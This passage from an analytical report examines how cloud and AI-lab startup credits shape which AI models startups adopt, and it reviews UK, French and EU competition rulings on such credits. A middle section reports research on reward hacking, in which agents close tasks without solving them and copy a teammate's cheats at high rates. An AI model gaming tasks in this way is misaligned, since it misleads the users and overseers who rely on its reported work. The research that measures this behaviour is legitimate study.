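If switching costs $8,000, which the email startup might spend on changing its prompts and testing a new model, almost all the crowding out would be temporary. If it costs $100,000, which is closer to the cost of moving a whole product to another cloud, most of the crowding out would last at least a year. Even a low switching cost might keep some startups where they are, because busy founders who see no obvious problem may never compare the alternatives.

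Credits could favour a safer model while they last, and their end could then push startups away from it. Suppose the credits cover both a safer model and an open model, and that once they end the safer one costs $120,000 a year and the open one $24,000. The 48 of the 100 startups that value the safer model's advantages at less than the $96,000 difference would then want to switch. If switching cost $8,000, four of those 48 would stay.

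Some evidence suggests that companies move work to cheaper models as they grow. ICONIQ reported in January 2026 that, according to executives in its network, many companies were sending most of their work to small or specially trained models and using the strongest ones only for difficult tasks. According to SaaStr (2026), a publication for software founders, open-source models made up 40% of the application layer in ICONIQ's survey from that spring. All four open-weight models that Gray Swan tested cheated more often than Claude Opus 5, and much more often than Claude Fable 5.2.

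But in the same survey, the share of companies using Anthropic's models rose from 51% to 81% in six months. Companies may therefore have been adding a strong closed model for some tasks and using a cheap one for the rest. Whether that is less safe depends on which tasks go to which model. The email startup would risk little by using a cheap model to sort messages into folders, but it would risk more if that model could also issue refunds.

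Lower prices also give startups a reason to test new models, and a startup already testing them to save money could check for cheating at the same time. It could give each model 100 past complaints, including some that the model could close without solving, and count how often each model does this. If a cheap model cheated on 3 complaints and an expensive one on 2, the startup would have little reason to pay more.

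### Many products on one model

A startup's choice of model affects its own customers, but if hundreds of startups choose the same model, a fault in it could harm all their customers at once.

Suppose 200 startups use the same model, which has a 5% chance each year of a serious fault, such as a new trick that lets attackers take control of it. On average, 10 startups a year would be affected, but in any one year the number would be either zero or 200. If the startups were spread evenly over four models, each with an independent 5% chance of a fault, the average would still be 10. The chance that at least one group of 50 is affected would rise to about 18.5%, but the chance that all 200 are affected in the same year would fall from one in 20 to one in 160,000.

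Whether spreading out is better depends on what goes wrong. If each startup's customers can wait a day for a fix, spreading out makes little difference. But if all the startups answer patients' messages for hospitals, a failure that hits all of them at once would be much worse than several small ones, because the hospitals would have nobody to turn to.

The calculation also assumes that faults in different models are independent. Models from different labs learn from much of the same text and often use similar training methods, so one attack may work on several of them. In that case, using four models would give less protection than the example suggests.

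Only a few labs supply the strongest models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 of the world's largest companies. In the report on that survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) describe the market as an "emerging oligopoly", meaning that a handful of firms dominate it.

Credits could make startups' choices of model more or less varied. If one lab gave the largest credits to every company in an accelerator, most of the batch might build on that lab's models. But several companies now compete to give credits away, and each favours different models. A batch with credits from both OpenAI and Anthropic would probably use a wider mix of models than one with credits from either alone.

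Many companies use several models, which can protect them against shared faults. Datadog, which sells software-monitoring tools, reports in *State of AI Engineering* that more than 70% of organisations use three or more models. ICONIQ found that companies building AI products used an average of about 3.3 in mid-2026. But most companies on Azure relied on one model for nearly all their work, and a company with three models gains little protection if two of them handle only tests. It is better protected if it has already checked that a second model can take over the main work.

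Faults can also spread between AI agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six leading models, with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated most of the time after they saw a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted as valid work, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

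Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with no earlier work to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A low score from a test of single agents may therefore not predict well how a model behaves in a product that uses many agents. The email startup might have one agent draft replies, another check them and a third close the complaint. If one of them learned to close complaints without solving them and left a record of it, the others might copy it. Agents from different startups might also exchange work, for example when one startup's product books a delivery through another's. One company's cheap model could then affect a company that had paid for a safer one.

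## What competition authorities concluded and what rules apply

In July 2025 the UK's CMA decided that cloud credits were not harming competition, but warned that they could later. France went further and passed a law that limits how long credits last. Both focused mainly on competition between cloud providers. Only some of the remedies that regulators and critics have proposed would affect which AI model a startup builds on.

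### The complaints against credits

Two small cloud providers and some former employees of UKCloud, a former British provider, told the CMA that the largest companies' credits kept smaller rivals from growing, according to its *Cloud MI provisional decision report* from early 2025.

Civo, one of the two providers, called the credits a loss leader, a product sold at a loss to win customers who will pay later. It said one large provider had offered a small provider's customer three years of free computing to move, and another had offered $500,000 to a different small provider's customer. Civo gives credits too, but said it could not match these offers. Small clouds mainly look for startups and small businesses, which are also the customers most sensitive to cost.

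A small provider can lose a customer to a large one that offers credits, even if the small provider's normal prices are lower. For example, a startup whose computing costs $100,000 a year from a large provider and $80,000 from a small one would pay the large provider nothing in the first year if it received a $100,000 credit.

| Years of use | Total paid to the large provider | Total paid to the small provider |
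|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $80,000 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| 3 | $200,000 | $240,000 |
| 5 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The small provider is 20% cheaper, but the startup would have to stay for more than five years to save money with it. To match the large provider over three years, the small one would have to cut its price to about $66,700 a year.

Once the credit ends, the startup could save $20,000 a year by moving to the small provider. If the move took two engineers a month and cost $32,000, the startup would recover that in about 19 months. Many young companies wouldn't bother, which fits Civo's complaint that customers don't come back. They might also stay because they prefer the large provider. Large customers told the CMA that the range of services was among the most important factors in choosing a main cloud.

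The former UKCloud employees worried that a small provider that loses startups to credits earns less, so it has less money for data centres and falls further behind over time. They said AWS was offering $500,000 to startups that wanted to build generative AI products, and that large companies commonly received offers of a similar size.

The Startup Coalition, which lobbies for British startups, told the CMA that startups were very protective of any scheme that made cloud services cheaper and would have major concerns about an attempt to limit free credits.

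Google has ties to groups on both sides of the debate over credits. It supports the Startup Coalition, as the CMA noted. Google Cloud also belongs to the Open Cloud Coalition, which has 18 members, including Civo, and complained to the CMA about the largest providers' credits. Google also gives large credits. Neither group's position is therefore a good guide to what Google wants. Nearly everyone who gave evidence about credits had a commercial interest in the outcome.

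### Why the CMA found no harm

The CMA treated credits as a kind of discount. It chose not to act against them because they help small customers, especially startups, try out services cheaply, and because they are small compared with the other discounts that cloud providers give.

Ofcom, which studied the market before the CMA, found that providers gave 10 to 15 times as much in committed spend discounts as in credits, and about four times as much in discounts for reserved instances and savings plans. In both of these, a customer promises to spend a certain amount on a particular service, such as rented machines. Credits made up roughly 5–7% of the three combined.

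In its provisional report, the CMA concluded that credits had too little effect to keep rivals out or harm competition. It added that large providers' pricing and discounting in general could become a barrier for smaller rivals in future.

Civo objected in a letter of 17 February 2025, *CMA Cloud Services Market Investigation Provisional Decision*. It called credits a "Trojan Horse to vendor lock-in" and said it had already lost business worth many hundreds of thousands of pounds. It said customers promised to return when their credits ran out but never did. Civo asked the CMA to study the long-term effects before finishing its report, and to consider capping the value of credits and making it easier for customers to leave once their credits end.

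Civo also compared large credits to predatory pricing, in which a company sells below cost to weaken its rivals and later raises prices to recover the loss. The recovery is harder to show, because a provider can't easily raise list prices only for the startups that are stuck with it. According to the CMA, AWS and Microsoft have earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, as one would expect if they were recovering early losses. But the CMA attributed those returns to the lack of competition in the market as a whole and did not find that credits had caused them.

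The CMA's final decision of July 2025 reached the same conclusion in slightly more cautious words. The CMA accepted that credits could hurt small providers that could not match them, but did not think credits were harming competition "at present". It said the harm could appear later if the value of credits grew or their scope changed. In the provisional report, it had given this kind of warning only about large providers' pricing in general.

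Some critics thought the CMA had made a serious mistake. An opinion article in Tech Monitor called credits one of the most damaging forms of lock-in and said providers used them to bind customers into long-term commitments. Startup credits don't normally work that way, since a startup can leave whenever it likes. The description better fits the credits large companies get for moving systems into the cloud, which can come on top of a committed spend agreement.

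### How well the reasoning fits 2026

The CMA asked whether credits make it harder for cloud providers to compete. If a startup with Azure credits picked GPT over Claude because the credits covered only GPT, this would not affect the CMA's answer, because the startup would be an Azure customer either way. The decision is therefore not evidence that credits have no effect on which model startups choose.

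Ofcom's estimate is also old, so it can't include much use of AI models. Ofcom published it in October 2023, about a week after Amazon Bedrock became generally available and six months before AWS let startups spend their credits on Claude and other third-party models.

A second problem is that credits can be small in total but large for each customer who receives them. Suppose a provider gives a 10% discount to 1,000 large customers with bills of $10 million each, for a total of $1 billion. It also gives 800 startups $100,000 each in credits, for a total of $80 million. The discounts are worth 12.5 times as much as the credits, which is within Ofcom's range. But each large customer still pays 90% of its bill, while a startup with a $100,000 bill pays nothing. The size of the discounts given to large companies therefore matters very little to a small provider that sells mainly to startups.

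The CMA said it could change its view if the value or scope of credits changed. The next table compares the largest published offers that the CMA recorded in October 2024 with those of late 2026.

| Company | October 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | $100,000, plus up to $300,000 for AI | $100,000 or $200,000, depending on the page, plus an unstated amount for AI |
| Microsoft | $150,000 | $150,000 |
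| Google | $200,000, or $350,000 for AI startups | $200,000, or $350,000 for AI startups |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Not part of the CMA's comparison | $500,000 each for every startup in Y Combinator |

The cloud providers' published credit limits have barely changed. The growth in credits has come from the AI labs, whose offers to Y Combinator companies could reach $800 million a year at list price. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because most of the startups are outside the UK and few will use their full credit, but token credits are now large enough to take into account.

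Token credits may not help Civo's case, though. A startup can use OpenAI's token credits whether its servers are with Civo or AWS, so they don't push it towards a large cloud. If a lab's token credits mean a startup spends less of its cloud credit on models, the startup also has less reason to choose a cloud for its credits. Token credits could therefore strongly affect which lab a startup chooses while doing little harm to competition between clouds.

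The total value of credits that UK startups use would test the CMA's warning better than published credit limits, which don't show how many startups reach them. If committed spend discounts stayed the same, credits would have to grow 10 to 15 times to equal them. The CMA did not say how much growth would concern it.

The CMA also found that AI played only a limited role in customers' choice of cloud. It thought AI had not yet changed competition much, because sales of access to AI models were a small part of the providers' business and customers who bought models did not necessarily buy many more of the provider's other services. But it expected AI to become more important over time.

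The first reason has weakened quickly. In the first half of 2026, the three clouds handled more than three times the Anthropic sales that Amazon and Google handled in all of 2025. These figures are worldwide and cover only one lab, but they show how fast the business is growing.

Models can also be a much bigger share of a startup's cloud bill than they are for the established companies that gave the CMA most of its evidence. The imaginary email startup would spend $13,200 a month on Claude Fable 5.2 and $5,000 on servers, so the model would be 73% of its bill. AWS credits would cover both until they ran out, while with Azure credits the startup would have to pay the $13,200 in cash. A founder who knew this would have a strong reason to choose AWS.

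Claude and OpenAI's models are now sold almost everywhere, so a company that pays cash has less reason to pick a cloud for its models. AI may therefore influence the choice of cloud most for startups with credits, because the same model costs them a different amount on each cloud.

### France's limit on how long credits last

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, began looking into the cloud market at about the same time as the UK, opening a public consultation in July 2022. In February 2023 it heard from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, from the French providers OVHcloud, Scaleway and 3DS Outscale, and from Cigref, an association of large French companies. Like Civo, some smaller European providers also give credits. OVHcloud offered startups up to €100,000 in credits, according to the CMA.

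French legislators then included a limit on credits in the law to secure and regulate the digital space (SREN, from its French initials). They adopted it on 10 April 2024, and it became law on 21 May, according to *La loi SREN, en clair* (Latawiec, 2025), a fact sheet from the French provider Cloud Temple.

The law lets a cloud provider give a business a credit only for a limited time. A government decree must define the types of credit and set a maximum period for each. No period can be longer than a year, including renewals.

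The one-year ceiling took shape in September 2023. Le Hénanff (2023), in *Amendement n° CS949*, argued that "credits" varied so much that the government should set the limit for each type by decree. The committee adopted the amendment, which also left the renewal rules to the decree. Nine days later, Naegelen, Youssouffa and colleagues (2023), in *Amendement n° 498*, agreed that credits needed a time limit but proposed raising the ceiling to 18 months. They did not move the amendment. The final law was stricter than the committee's version because it counts renewals towards the one-year limit.

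The government expected to issue the decree on credits in November 2024. The Assemblée nationale still listed it as pending in a table of the law's progress that included decrees from late April 2025. A separate decree on making cloud services work together took effect on 2 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2025-484 on implementing Article 29 of Law No. 2024-449*. Even without the decree on credits, the law requires some time limit on them, but this changes little because the large providers' startup credits already expire.

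A one-year maximum would affect the cloud providers much more than the labs, because cloud credits can last two years or more, while the labs' token credits usually expire after one. The French rule might not cover token credits at all, since it applies to providers of cloud computing and the labs might argue that they sell something else.

Microsoft's offer would lose the most. A startup that used $3,000 of Azure services a month, the level Microsoft asks for before it grants the largest credit, would use $36,000 of the $150,000 in a year, or 24%.

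### The EU's rules on leaving a cloud

The EU's Data Act, adopted in December 2023, deals with switching providers rather than credits. Two of its chapters are meant to make switching easier, according to *Ambitions 2030* (2025), a strategy document from Arcep, the French telecoms regulator. France introduced some of these measures early in its SREN law and gave Arcep the job of drawing up pricing rules.

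From 12 January 2027, the Data Act will replace the French provisions on data transfer fees and bar providers from charging EU customers to move their data out when they switch providers. Latawiec lists only the transfer fees as being replaced, so the French limit on credits should stay in force. French law could then limit how long a Paris startup's credit lasts, while EU law would let the startup move its data out for free when the credit ends.

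US regulators have done less about credits. FTC staff listed them as a subject for future research when they published their study of the AI partnerships.

### Voluntary steps by AWS and Microsoft

The CMA took no action on credits, but it found three problems in the UK cloud market. A few companies dominate it, customers find it hard to switch or use several clouds, and Microsoft's licensing terms make its software more expensive or harder to use on rival clouds. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% above a competitive level, UK customers would pay about £500 million more a year.

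The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services. This status lets the CMA set binding rules for a company's conduct, and the group called it the only remedy that could deal with all the problems it had found. By the end of October 2025, the CMA had given the status to Apple and Google in other markets. Giving it to AWS and Microsoft would have made it easier to act on credits later, because the CMA can revise the rules as a market changes.

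The board chose a lighter approach. On 31 March 2026 it accepted a set of promises from the two companies and did not open a cloud investigation. According to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, a law firm's summary, AWS and Microsoft agreed to:

- remove or reduce egress fees for customers who switch or use several clouds
- charge no more than cost for moving data between clouds that a customer uses together
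- connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's
- extend to the UK the technical standards they had adopted to comply with the Data Act

None of these steps changes the terms of credits. They are voluntary, as Slaughter and May's *Competition Regulatory Newsletter* (2026) points out, so the CMA can't enforce them as it could a formal undertaking. AWS put its promises in an addendum for UK customers, according to Computer Weekly. The CMA said it could still return to the formal process if the voluntary steps failed.

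Some of the promises depend heavily on the companies' goodwill. AWS said it would work with the CMA on particular technical obstacles that customers reported, but only at its own discretion, according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. There is some reason to doubt that goodwill, because the CMA found in its provisional report that AWS and Microsoft had met some customers' requests for services that worked better with other clouds but had turned down many more.

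The CMA also explained why a large provider might hold back from making it easier to switch. Easier switching helps a company win its rivals' customers, but it also helps the company's own customers leave. Suppose AWS has 1,000 customers and a smaller rival has 100. If both make switching easier and 5% of each company's customers move to the other, AWS would lose 50 customers and gain 5, so it would have a reason to delay the change, while the smaller rival would benefit from it.

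Computer Weekly reported that Mark Boost, Civo's chief executive, called the July 2025 findings a "gesture, rather than a reset". In 2026 he argued that voluntary arrangements would have no real impact, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*. The same article reported that the Open Cloud Coalition wanted the CMA to act quickly if the companies broke their promises.

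The CMA reviewed progress on 16 October 2026 and found that AWS and Microsoft had done much of what they promised. They had connected their data centres to rivals', starting with Google, and dropped the fees for customers who move their data to another provider (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud*). They had also set up ways for customers and rivals to ask for better links between services, and offered AI tools to help customers move. Barriers to switching providers and to using several clouds remained (Reuters, 2026, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*).

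The CMA now wants the companies to make it easier to manage logins and access across clouds and to move systems between providers. On 19 November it asked developers about their use of access management and Kubernetes, a tool for running software in containers, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). The questionnaire also asked how easily they could switch clouds, and replies were due by 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026). The next progress report is due in spring 2027. The CMA has not ruled out a full cloud investigation.

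The CMA has gone further with Microsoft's business software. Its *Proposed decision* (2026), also published on 16 October, would give Microsoft strategic market status in this market, which covers Windows, Office, security tools, server software and databases. The CMA plans to look early on at how Microsoft licenses software to rival clouds and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. Microsoft disagrees and says all its products, including Copilot, work openly with others. The CMA expects to decide by February 2027.

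### What each remedy would change

Some of these remedies, and some that critics and founders have asked for, would affect startups' choice of AI model, while others would affect only their choice of cloud provider.

| Remedy | Status | Effect on choice of model | Effect on choice of cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter time limits on credits | French law, with the decree still pending in spring 2025 | Indirect, and not always in the expected direction | Startups face the full price sooner |
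| Cap on the value of credits | Proposed by Civo | Less credit to spend on covered models | Small providers can compete more easily |
| Credits that work on any model | AWS comes close on Bedrock | Direct | May make the large clouds more attractive |
| Clear labels on what credits cover | Requested by founders in a petition to Microsoft | Fewer mistakes, but perhaps more steering | Small |
| Free data transfer on leaving | EU law from January 2027; voluntary in the UK | Almost none | Slightly cheaper to leave |
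| Shared login and access systems | Requested by the CMA | Easier to use a model from another cloud | Easier to switch or use several |

A time limit ends the subsidy sooner, when a startup has probably built less on the provider's services and can leave more easily. But it can also push the startup towards a covered model while the credit lasts, as the earlier example of models A and B shows. The startup has a $150,000 credit and spends $90,000 a year on other services that the credit covers. Model A, which the credit covers, costs $120,000 a year, and Model B, which it doesn't, costs $60,000 a year. The next table shows the startup's total cash bill over two years.

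| Credit lasts | With model A | With model B | Extra cost of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $270,000 | $150,000 | $120,000 |
| One year | $270,000 | $210,000 | $60,000 |

With a two-year credit, the startup's other services use the whole amount, so the credit does not reduce the extra cost of choosing A. With a one-year credit, a startup that chooses B leaves $60,000 unused. Choosing A avoids that waste, which narrows the cost gap, although B is still cheaper overall. If the provider also halved the credit to $75,000, the other services would use all of it in the first year, and A would again cost $120,000 more.

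The French rule could therefore make it easier to leave a cloud while making the models that the cloud's credits cover more attractive. Much depends on whether a provider keeps its offer at the same size, which would leave more startups with credit to spare, or cuts it in line with the shorter period.

Civo's proposal to cap the value of credits avoids this problem because a smaller credit leaves less to spare, but it would hurt founders more directly. The email startup with $500,000 in the bank and costs of $40,000 a month would last about 16.5 months with a $500,000 token credit for a year. With a credit capped at $50,000, it would last 13.75 months, about five weeks longer than with no credit. The Startup Coalition's objection to limits is strongest against a cap like this, because startups would lose money now for a chance of more competition later.

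Requiring credits to work on any model would do the most to let startups choose the model they prefer. In the earlier example of 100 startups choosing between two equally priced models, 60 gave up the safer one when the credit covered only the other, and none did when it covered both. AWS already comes close to this for the models on Bedrock, so it is technically possible. Microsoft could do the same by letting startups spend Azure credits on Claude.

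The provider would bear the cost, because it would have to pay the lab its share of each sale. Under the earlier assumptions, a dollar of credit costs the provider 30 cents if spent on its own model and 74 cents if spent on Claude. A provider willing to lose $45,000 on a startup could offer $150,000 in credits for its own model but only about $61,000 for Claude. If the rule applied to every provider, startups would have a freer choice of model but probably less credit to spend.

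The rule could also make the large clouds stronger. A startup whose AWS credit pays for every leading model has little reason to look elsewhere, and Civo, which can't match the credit, would find it even harder to win that startup. A regulator would have to decide whether it cared more about competition between clouds or between AI models. The CMA's cloud inquiry was about cloud providers, so it would have had little reason to require such a rule.

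Better labels, which Tominaga's petition requested, would cost much less. A message such as "your credits do not cover this model" would have spared With Further most of its $17,493 bill. The CMA similarly said that some technical barriers to switching may be unavoidable, but the lack of clear information about them was "clearly not intrinsic" to cloud services, so providers could fix it.

Labels would not make Claude any cheaper on Azure, and they might lead more startups to choose models their credits cover. Some founders used Claude in Foundry only because they thought it was free, and would have picked GPT if they had known it wasn't. With a clear label, the credit rules would steer such startups more effectively, but the label would still be an improvement because founders would know the actual prices when they chose.

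Free data transfer barely affects the choice of model, because prompts contain so little data. The email startup would save only $180 even if it moved everything it stored. Free transfer matters more to companies that store a lot of data.

Shared systems for logins and access could make it easier for startups to use models from other clouds. If the email startup keeps its messages on AWS and wants to use Gemini, it has to manage a second set of keys and access rules. If the two clouds recognised each other's access rules, its engineers could set up access once. The startup could then choose a model from another cloud without moving the rest of its product, though its AWS credits still wouldn't pay for that model.

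The Microsoft proposal could affect AI startups in a different way, by giving them more customers. If a company that uses Office can easily choose an assistant other than Copilot, a startup selling one has a better chance of winning the contract. By choosing an assistant, the company would also indirectly choose a model, because each assistant runs on the model its maker selected, possibly one first picked because of a credit.
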